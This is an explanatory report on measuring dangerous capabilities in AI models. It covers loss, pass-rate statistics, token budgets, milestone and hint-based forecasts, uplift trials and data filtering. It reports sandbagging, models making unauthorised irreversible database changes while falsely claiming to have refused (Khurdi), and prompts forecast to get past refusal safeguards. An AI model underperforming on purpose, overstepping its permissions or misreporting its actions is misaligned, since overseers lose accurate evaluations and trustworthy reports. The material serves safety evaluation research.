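Despite these failures, loss has practical advantages over task tests, one of which is that it takes less work to measure. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular solution, an evaluator might need millions of attempts to see it once, but can measure the model's loss on it in a single pass. The evaluator also doesn't need to build a realistic test environment, get the model to attempt the task or carry out a dangerous procedure.

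Evaluators can also measure loss on models that can't yet do anything useful, because even an early checkpoint that can't follow an instruction assigns a probability to every token of a text. Springer and colleagues chose perplexity over accuracy for their experiments on small models because it is smoother and less noisy. Loss can also reveal progress while the pass rate is still zero.

As with forecasting, loss is most reliable for comparing similar models on text close to the skill in question. Then pretraining loss can even help predict performance after post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on human chess games, then on worked examples of reasoning, and finally with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. When the amount of reinforcement learning compute was held fixed, pretraining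 loss predicted performance on the puzzles well.

Chess is a narrow, well-defined domain, and the researchers controlled every stage of training. A developer with a similar curve for a dangerous skill could estimate the effect of post-training before doing it. But the curve would apply only to that training recipe and a stated amount of reinforcement learning. If another company applied ten times as much reinforcement learning to the same base model, the pretraining loss would be the same, but the model might be far more capable.

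## When does task success mislead about risk?

An evaluator can't use pretraining loss to see how much post-training has added to a model, but can test the finished model on tasks. The pass rate may understate the danger if the model had too few attempts, too small a budget or a reason to refuse. It may overstate the danger if the tasks are easier than the harmful activity, or if training prepared the model for that kind of test.

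### What a zero score rules out

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task 50 times out of 50. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, this result has a probability of $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that would still produce *n* straight failures 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8%, so the evaluator can't exclude a rate of 5%. A model with a true success rate of 3% would have a 22% chance of failing all 50 attempts, but an attacker who made 100 attempts with it would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

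The number of failures an evaluator needs to see depends on how many times an attacker will try. To be 95% confident that 100 attempts have at most a 10% chance of producing at least one success, an evaluator needs about 2,840 failures in a row. Running that many trials is practical for a short hacking exercise but not for a procedure that takes a week, so some evaluators also give credit for partial progress.

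The bound covers only the tasks the evaluator sampled. Fifty failures on one software flaw are no evidence about a different flaw. One failure on each of 50 flaws bounds the model's average success rate, but not its rate on any particular flaw. If a model always exploits 2% of flaws and never exploits the rest, a random sample of 50 flaws will include none that it can exploit 36% of the time.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single run misses a problem. Khurdi gave nine models access to a simulated company database and set them 20 tasks, repeating each 8 to 32 times and checking for unauthorised and irreversible changes. This tests harmful behaviour more than ability, but the same statistics apply. No model caused damage on every run of any task. In the main development set, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage at least once, and a single run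 would have missed it 80% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, an evaluator would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage at least once.

### Budgets and tools

Repeating a test doesn't help if every attempt fails for the same avoidable reason, such as a token budget that is too small. The token budget limits how much text a model can process before the test stops. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On TerminalBench, a public set of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large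 budgets to understand what recent models can do.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports substantial gains from larger compute budgets in mathematics and expert-level questions too. Newer models scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. An evaluator who keeps last year's budget to make scores comparable may therefore miss much of the difference between model generations.

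More tokens don't always help, though. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A much larger budget barely improved its success rate, so it mostly ran out of tokens because it was stuck. Across release periods, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at inference to make up the difference.

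An evaluator can check whether success levels off as the token budget grows without rerunning every test. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescores completed runs under smaller budgets. A run that succeeded after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at 1 million and a success at 5 million. On Cybench, success rose with the budget. On a benchmark of defensive security work, the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower bound on ability. If it is flat, the evaluator has shown that more tokens won't help with those tools and prompts, but other tools might.

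### Refusals, underperformance and grading

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of an OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). One benchmark measured whether the model could help someone get past the screening of DNA orders. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request. An unreleased version without biological safeguards refused none and scored 69.8%. If an evaluator counted refusals as failures, the same underlying model would score 0% with the production safeguards and 69.8% without the biological ones, so the 0% would describe only the public service.

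Evaluators who can't get a version of the model without safeguards often leave refused questions out of the score. But the refused questions may be unusually hard or easy. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly, leaving out the refusals gives a score of 60%, but the model could have scored anywhere from 36% to 76% if it had answered every question.

Refusal rates are also a poor guide to which model knows more. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and found that models with similar hazardous knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted persistent requests. Refusals can change after release. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless biology prompts to about 57% in early November 2026.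 A pass rate measured through a publicly available service can therefore go out of date within weeks.

Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that a model could hide dangerous abilities during tests, and that these could then surface after release. An evaluator can't tell sandbagging from inability by the score alone, and extra attempts won't help if the model underperforms on all of them. An evaluator should be suspicious if a model does worse than a weaker related model, or if its score rises sharply after a small amount of fine-tuning on other material.

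Even when a model does try, the grader may get the result wrong. In Khurdi's experiment, one model family made a forbidden change while saying it had refused. Anyone grading the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal, but Khurdi's program caught the change by comparing the database before and after. Graders can also overstate how usable harmful answers are. The language model that Jin and colleagues used as a grader gave scores 18.4 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than three human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

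### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied how much this affects comparisons. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to pretraining data. Then they fitted the formula

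$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is pretraining compute and *r* is the score for guessing. Scores start to rise when $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, at a rate of α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed similar trends.

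A further experiment suggests that much of the newer models' original advantage came from the test format. Evaluators can score multiple-choice benchmarks without listing the options, by measuring which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Under this method, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC Challenge or HellaSwag, but they led by 12 and 11 points, respectively, when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice.

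The same fine-tuning reduced the amount of pretraining at which an ability seemed to emerge. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to rise at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly 23 times less. Switching to the Brier score did not remove the jump seen before fine-tuning.

In these results, raw task scores exaggerated how much newer models had improved and made older models look incapable when a little fine-tuning would have revealed or created the ability. Which score matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can only use a model as released gets its unadjusted performance, while someone with the parameters can fine-tune it. But fine-tuning on 600,000 worked problems teaches a model some mathematics as well as the format, and an attacker may have far less data on a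 dangerous skill.

### From biology benchmarks to the laboratory

An accurate score can still exaggerate the danger if the test leaves out part of the harmful activity. Evaluators can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use safer proxy tasks. Many biology benchmarks consist of written questions, some with images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* points out that benchmarks built on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

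Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what people can already do:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A *U* of 1 means that AI gives no benefit. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the system has created a new threat. In a small study, an infinite *U* would be weak evidence of a new threat, because zero successes among ten unaided people are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

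Two studies of novices using mid-2025 models produced very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific and programming experience, each worked under one of these two conditions. They could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

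Access to the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory problems, novices scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, or 5.4 times as high. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. Many participants were therefore failing to get the best answers from the models or to recognise them.

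*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the trial, 77 novices could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers, and staff gave no technical help. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

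| | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core tasks: forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core tasks: actual completion | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Cell growth alone: actual completion | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Only nine people completed all the core tasks, five of them without AI. The uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance the smallest uplift that would be dangerous, such as fivefold, and to test whether the result excludes it. By that standard, the trial is reassuring about those models and participants, because the interval excludes a fivefold uplift, though not a doubling. Forecasters in the Forecasting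 Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

The study found signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the internet group. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an uplift factor of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

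*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that benchmarks exaggerate risk only partly because they ignore hands-on skill. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that laboratory technique was the obstacle. But many had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given wrong advice on what was essentially a computer problem.

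In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' own results lend this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected.

The trial may also understate what current models can add. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for experts. Users may also improve. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in its account of the trial (METR, 2026) that participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models. For example, 40%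 never uploaded an image.

Trials like this are too slow to repeat for every model. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, so researchers would need human trials only for occasional checks. Such a regression would need results from many trials, though, and the two studies here found a fivefold uplift on a virology test and no uplift in completing laboratory work.

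### When a test becomes too easy

Companies could once cite biology benchmarks as evidence of safety because models scored below experts. METR explains that this argument stopped working when models overtook experts on most of these benchmarks. A benchmark can stop providing this evidence long before scores approach 100%. At 61%, the virology test can still distinguish better models from worse ones, but it can no longer show that a model falls short of an expert.

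A saturated test can't separate strong models. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity suite, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The longest task would take a person 12 hours, so AISI couldn't determine how much harder tasks must be before the models become unreliable.

A perfect score leaves the same kind of statistical uncertainty as a zero score. If a model succeeds in all 50 attempts at a task, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 94.2%. If a harmful procedure has 20 such steps and the model must get every one right, its chance of completing the procedure could be anywhere from 30% to nearly 100%. The evaluator needs longer or harder tasks to narrow that range.

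### When failure counts as inability

Despite these problems, task success is more directly connected to harm than loss is. A threat model describes who might cause harm and the steps they would have to take. If a model completes one of those steps, the evaluator has direct evidence about the threat. An evaluator who has only a loss must first use a curve fitted to pass rates to work out what success rate it implies. Evaluators can also correct many of the errors in task tests by running better tests, as SecureBio did when it also tested a version without biological safeguards.

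A failed test is evidence of inability only if the test could have detected the ability. The evaluator should show that a human expert or a stronger model can complete the task with the same tools and grading. The model under test should have no safeguards that make it refuse, and the evaluator should report any remaining refusals separately. Scores should have stopped rising with larger budgets, better tools and fine-tuning on related problems. The model should also have failed enough attempts to show that its success rate is too low for a persistent attacker to use.

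A model that fails a proxy task may still be dangerous if the task is harder than the harmful activity. Failure is stronger evidence of safety when the task is easier than the harmful activity and an attacker couldn't avoid it. Growing cells would be such a task if every way of making a particular virus required it, but a model that couldn't explain how to grow them might still help an attacker who already knew.

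## What can be measured between loss and task success?

Evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate of zero whether a model is close to completing a dangerous task, and aggregate loss contains too little information about any one task to show this. They have therefore looked for graded measures, which detect progress before the first success. Each measure depends on an assumption about how the model would succeed, and when that assumption is wrong, the measure often understates the model's capability.

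### Splitting a task into milestones

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two such measures in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They were testing agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. Their first measure divides a task into milestones that the agent must reach in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and records how often it succeeds. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

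$$P(\text{task}) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} P(\text{milestone } j \mid \text{milestones } 1,\dots,j-1 \text{ completed})$$

If a task has three milestones and the agent completes each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 full attempts would probably produce no successes. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the evaluator can expect about ten successes on each. The standard error of the estimated success rate for the whole task falls from about three times the true rate to about half of it.

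*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with the actual success rates from 100 full runs of each of ten tasks, all of which GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. When a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate result correctly and in order, the actual rate lay within the confidence interval for nine of the ten tasks. When any run with the right final answer counted, the actual rate was above the upper confidence limit for seven of the ten.

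The estimates were too low because an agent can reach the right answer by a route that misses a milestone. Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks with steps that depend on one another, which favours the method, so the error is probably larger for open-ended work. For example, an agent can fix the bugs in a large program in many different orders, but a list of milestones allows only one order. The relative error was largest on the hardest task, which required the agent to edit a small program, run it and edit it again. The agent succeeded in 3% of runs, while the milestone estimate was 0.1% with an upper limit of 0.3%. If the task were dangerous, an error of that size could mean that an attacker needs dozens of attempts rather than the estimated thousand.

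### Putting a price on expert help

For tasks on which the agent fails even with milestones, Phuong and colleagues proposed a second measure, called expert best-of-N. At each step the agent generates *N* possible continuations, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert then goes down the list and takes the first one that seems likely to make progress. If that is option *i*, the expert's help costs

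$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)\ \text{bits}$$

Phuong and colleagues assumed that the expert will need option *i* with probability 1/(*i*(*i*+1)). These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1. As in compression, the number of bits for an option is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so the first option counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 bits and the tenth as 6.8 bits. An expert who chooses options 1, 3 and 2 over three steps has given 7.2 bits of help. This corresponds to a probability of 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1/144, which is the estimate of the agent's chance of completing the task alone.

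Højmark and colleagues tested these estimates on the same ten tasks, with 16 options at each step and three guided runs per task. Five of the tasks give an idea of the results:

| Task | Actual success | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit, run and re-edit a program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Write scripts for a number sequence | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
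| Calculate volumes of a refrigerant | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The expert estimates were too low on every task and bore little relation to the actual rates, because even a trivial step counts as at least 1 bit, which halves the estimate. The doubling task has eight milestones, and eight first choices at 1 bit each give 1/256, or 0.4%, which matches the estimate in the table. A correct calculation would weight each step by the probability that the agent takes it on its own, divided by the probability that it takes it under the expert's guidance. That weight is close to 1 when nearly every option makes progress.

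Højmark and colleagues point out that no conversion formula can fix this, because an evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task until it needs as many bits as a hard one. Ten trivial steps add up to 10 bits, almost exactly the same as a single step on which the expert has to go down to option 31. The bit count can also be too low. If only one continuation in 1,000 makes progress but one happens to be among the 16, the step is assigned a probability of at least 1/272, wherever that option is in the list.

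A guided run that completes a dangerous task is important evidence, however many bits it took, because an attacker with the same expertise could choose among the model's suggestions in the same way. But the bits do not measure how often the model would succeed on its own.

### What a failed attempt erases

When milestone tests end without a single success, the evaluator can put an upper limit on the success rate at each milestone. But the risk from an attacker who keeps trying also depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. A hacker who has stolen a password still has it when the next step fails, while a biologist whose cell culture becomes contaminated may have to start again.

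Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out how much this matters. Let *p* be a small chance of success at each of *k* milestones, and let *B* be the total number of attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. The chance of completing the task is approximately

$$B\,p^{k}\ \text{ if a failure erases everything,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}\ \text{ if it erases nothing}$$

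In the first case, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk. In the second, with four milestones, it multiplies the risk by 16.

Their example comes from Phuong and colleagues' paper, in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, an evaluator can conclude from this record, with 97.5% confidence, that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts, or within 185 using a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is 10 attempts.

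The figure of 10 is easy to check. Forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5% if the success rate at every milestone is 8.81%, because 0.9119 to the power of 40 is 0.025. When the agent keeps its progress, equal rates are the worst case that this record allows, and the agent completes the task if at least four of its attempts succeed. With ten attempts, the probability is

$$\sum_{j=4}^{10}\binom{10}{j}\,0.0881^{\,j}\;0.9119^{\,10-j} = 0.82\%$$

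With eleven attempts it is 1.20%, which exceeds the limit.

The difference grows with the number of attempts. To have the same confidence that a million attempts have at most a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed tests if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. In many cyberattacks the attacker can save files and passwords, so evaluators can't realistically run enough milestone tests to reach that confidence.

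These figures also assume that the agent can't skip a milestone, and that its chance of success in a real attack is never higher than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common cause can make the second assumption false. If one attacker in ten has a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards at every step, an evaluator who draws a new prompt for each test will find a success rate of 10% at each of two milestones, which suggests a 1% chance of passing both in two attempts. The actual chance is 10%, because the attackers who pass the first milestone are the ones who can pass the second.

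### Loss on a known solution

When expert help also failed, Phuong and colleagues used the probability the model assigned to a human-written solution. This probability, converted from the reference-solution loss, is a lower bound on the success rate.

Developers also use this kind of loss to track progress during training. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open model with 320 billion parameters for command-line work. While training it, the company measured bits per byte on held-out records of competent agents at work. It combined this measure with tests of the simpler abilities that make up long tasks, to find specific gaps.

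An evaluator could track a dangerous skill in the same way, given records of successful attacks. But each record covers only one way of doing the task. If it includes ten arbitrary choices, such as which of several programs to use for a search, and the model gives each recorded choice a probability of 5%, those choices alone reduce the probability of the record to about one in ten trillion. The model might still succeed nearly every time with the programs it prefers. Records also contain command output, which the model didn't write, so the evaluator should score only the model's own actions.

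In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), reference-solution loss ranked very weak models poorly. The paper took seven models that solved less than 1% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and established their true order by running each model 4,096 times per problem. The ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.33 with the true ranking, meaning it put 14 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order. For seven models that solved 1.7% to 3.0% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it got only 10 of 21 pairs right, about as many as guessing would.

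There may be no single true ranking of the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking by how many questions each model solved at least once in 50 attempts hardly agreed with the ranking by average success. The comparison depends on how many attempts an attacker can make, as it does for models before and after reinforcement learning.

### Making the task easier with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues mainly propose keeping task success as the measure but giving the model adjustable amounts of help. They tested three kinds of hint, including truncation and masking. Truncation puts the first part of a reference solution in the prompt. Masking supplies the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden. In both cases they removed the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it.

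The third kind, logit mixing, uses a stronger model as a teacher. A model computes its token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and this method adds the teacher's logits to those of the model under test:

$$z_{\text{mixed}} = z_{\text{model}} + H\, z_{\text{teacher}}$$

*H* is the hint level. When *H* is zero, the model works alone. As *H* rises, the teacher increasingly determines the answer. For truncation and masking, *H* is the share of the solution that the model can see.

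Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that almost never succeeded without help, and more hints had much the same effect as a larger model. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore fitted one formula to both:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\!\left(F,\ \ell + \frac{u-\ell}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C+\beta_2 H+\beta_3)}}\right)$$

*C* is the logarithm of training compute or of the number of parameters, *F* is the floor at which weak models score, and *ℓ* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of an S-shaped curve. The ratio of β₁ to β₂ determines how much help has the same effect as a given increase in scale. If β₁ is 2 per tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 8, revealing a quarter of the solution has the same effect as using ten times the compute. After fitting the formula to small models at many hint levels, the forecaster sets *H* to zero and *C* to the scale of the planned model.

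The most detailed test used Delphi, a series of open models whose training compute ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. On the math problems in GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² operations scored between 0.5% and 2% without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest model's score, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points, using only models with up to 10²⁰ operations and logit mixing with a Llama model that had the solution in its prompt. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

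This forecast covers a thousandfold increase in compute, the same as OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, but OpenAI had to leave out problems that its small models never solved. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, on GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Part of this gain arises because a few scores near zero do little to determine a curve. For one Qwen family, the standard curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score of almost 100% for a larger model that scored 12%.

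The method is less dependable than the median suggests. Most of the results come from averaging the masking and truncation forecasts. On Delphi, when the gap in compute exceeded tenfold, masking alone predicted scores that were much too low, and truncation alone predicted scores that were much too high. The average was good because these errors offset each other, which may not happen on another task. The random seed also mattered. The average error of the logit-mixing forecasts was 3.3 points with several training runs at most sizes, but 10.2 points with one run per size, which is all a developer would have after training each model once.

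The main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scored zero without hints. Those families would show how often hints predict an ability that doesn't appear.

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test the method on dangerous tasks, although they consider this worthwhile. Such a test would need correct reference solutions or a stronger teacher, and their version of logit mixing also requires the teacher and the model to share a tokenizer. A detailed reference solution for a biological weapon would itself be hazardous, and there may be no reference solution for an attack that nobody has carried out. Also, if the difficulty of a task lies in choosing the right approach, a hint containing the first lines of a solution removes most of that difficulty, and the smooth relation between help and scale may no longer hold.

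For long agent tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish. This resembles a milestone test, except that the evaluator can vary the starting point continuously. They also mention a method by Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in which a model can question a guide that knows the answer. Each reply adds a penalty based on how improbable the model found it. This would avoid the main fault of expert best-of-N, since a reply that the model could have predicted would add almost no penalty.

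### Revealing an ability early by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can play the same part as a hint. As mentioned earlier, it makes some abilities appear at a higher pretraining loss than they otherwise would, and more fine-tuning data moves the threshold further. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes this shift with two formulas:

$$\text{score} = b + a\,\max\big(0,\ \eta(D)-L\big), \qquad \eta(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c$$

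*L* is the pretraining loss, *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and η(*D*) is the loss at which scores begin to rise after fine-tuning on *D* examples. The other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then reduced *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the threshold for models without fine-tuning.

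For models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one on all four benchmarks. The stronger checkpoints were then left out to test how far ahead the method could predict. It predicted the threshold for models with up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only about twice the compute on tests of common sense and grammar.

That is a short warning compared with the thousandfold forecast from hints, though the two results aren't directly comparable, because one predicts where an ability begins and the other predicts a score. In a further experiment with Llama 2 on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the researchers predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model. They translated this into a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to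 500 billion, but there was no larger Llama 2 model on which to check the forecast. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats is roughly a threefold error in model size, so the method's accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

The method needs training examples for the task, typically at least a few hundred. For a dangerous skill, these may be harder to find than a single solution. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability the model already had or speeds up its development. This distinction doesn't matter for the risk from stolen parameters, because the score after fine-tuning measures that danger directly.

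### Forecasting rare behaviours from output probabilities

Hints and fine-tuning help to forecast what a larger model will do. A developer may also need to forecast what a finished model will do when many more people use it. Testers might try 1,000 prompts before release, while users send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour at that larger scale from small tests, using the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. A prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour on one attempt may still have an elicitation probability of 1% or 0.01%, so estimating this probability gives more information than recording only that the attempt failed.

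Most of the risk comes from the few most effective prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Using a result from the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-\gamma}$$

where *c* and γ are constants that they fit to the ten most effective prompts in the test. If the best prompt in 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and the best in 1,000 about 10⁻⁴, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by two thirds. The forecast is then 0.2% for the best prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the best in 100,000.

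Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used small samples of these to forecast the results for larger ones. Across all sample sizes and four Claude models, the forecast for the most effective prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the true value in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the prompts.

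The risk can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to work. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a one-in-50,000 chance of producing the instructions, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Testing only for prompts that work reliably would miss this risk.

For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which takes a single pass through the model. As with any reference solution, the same information in other words didn't count, so in a smaller experiment they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts still correctly predicted whether the best prompt would produce the term in more than half of its answers. But an answer can contain the right term and be useless, so this count was also only a proxy for harmful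 help.

The chat models in these experiments had learned to refuse such requests, so the forecasts mainly concern whether safeguards will hold, not whether a model is able to help. An evaluator could use the same calculation to study ability by counting correct solutions to a hard task from a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Both uses assume that later prompts resemble the ones in the test. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and did not study the effect of changing the kind of prompt. An attacker who refines the prompts that come closest to working may succeed much sooner than forecast.

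## Which measure shows that a dangerous capability has been removed?

A developer who has tried to remove an ability from a model needs evidence that no useful part of that ability remains. One common method is data filtering, which means deleting text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. Bengio and colleagues consider filtering promising, though it seems to work better against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

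Filtering training data is a good test case for comparing loss with task success, because researchers can train one model on filtered text and another on the unfiltered text, keep the rest of training the same, and measure both loss and task scores on each. In the studies so far, both measures mostly show that filtering removes some capability, but they are much less consistent about how much.

### Medicine as a stand-in

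Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They chose a harmless subject because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

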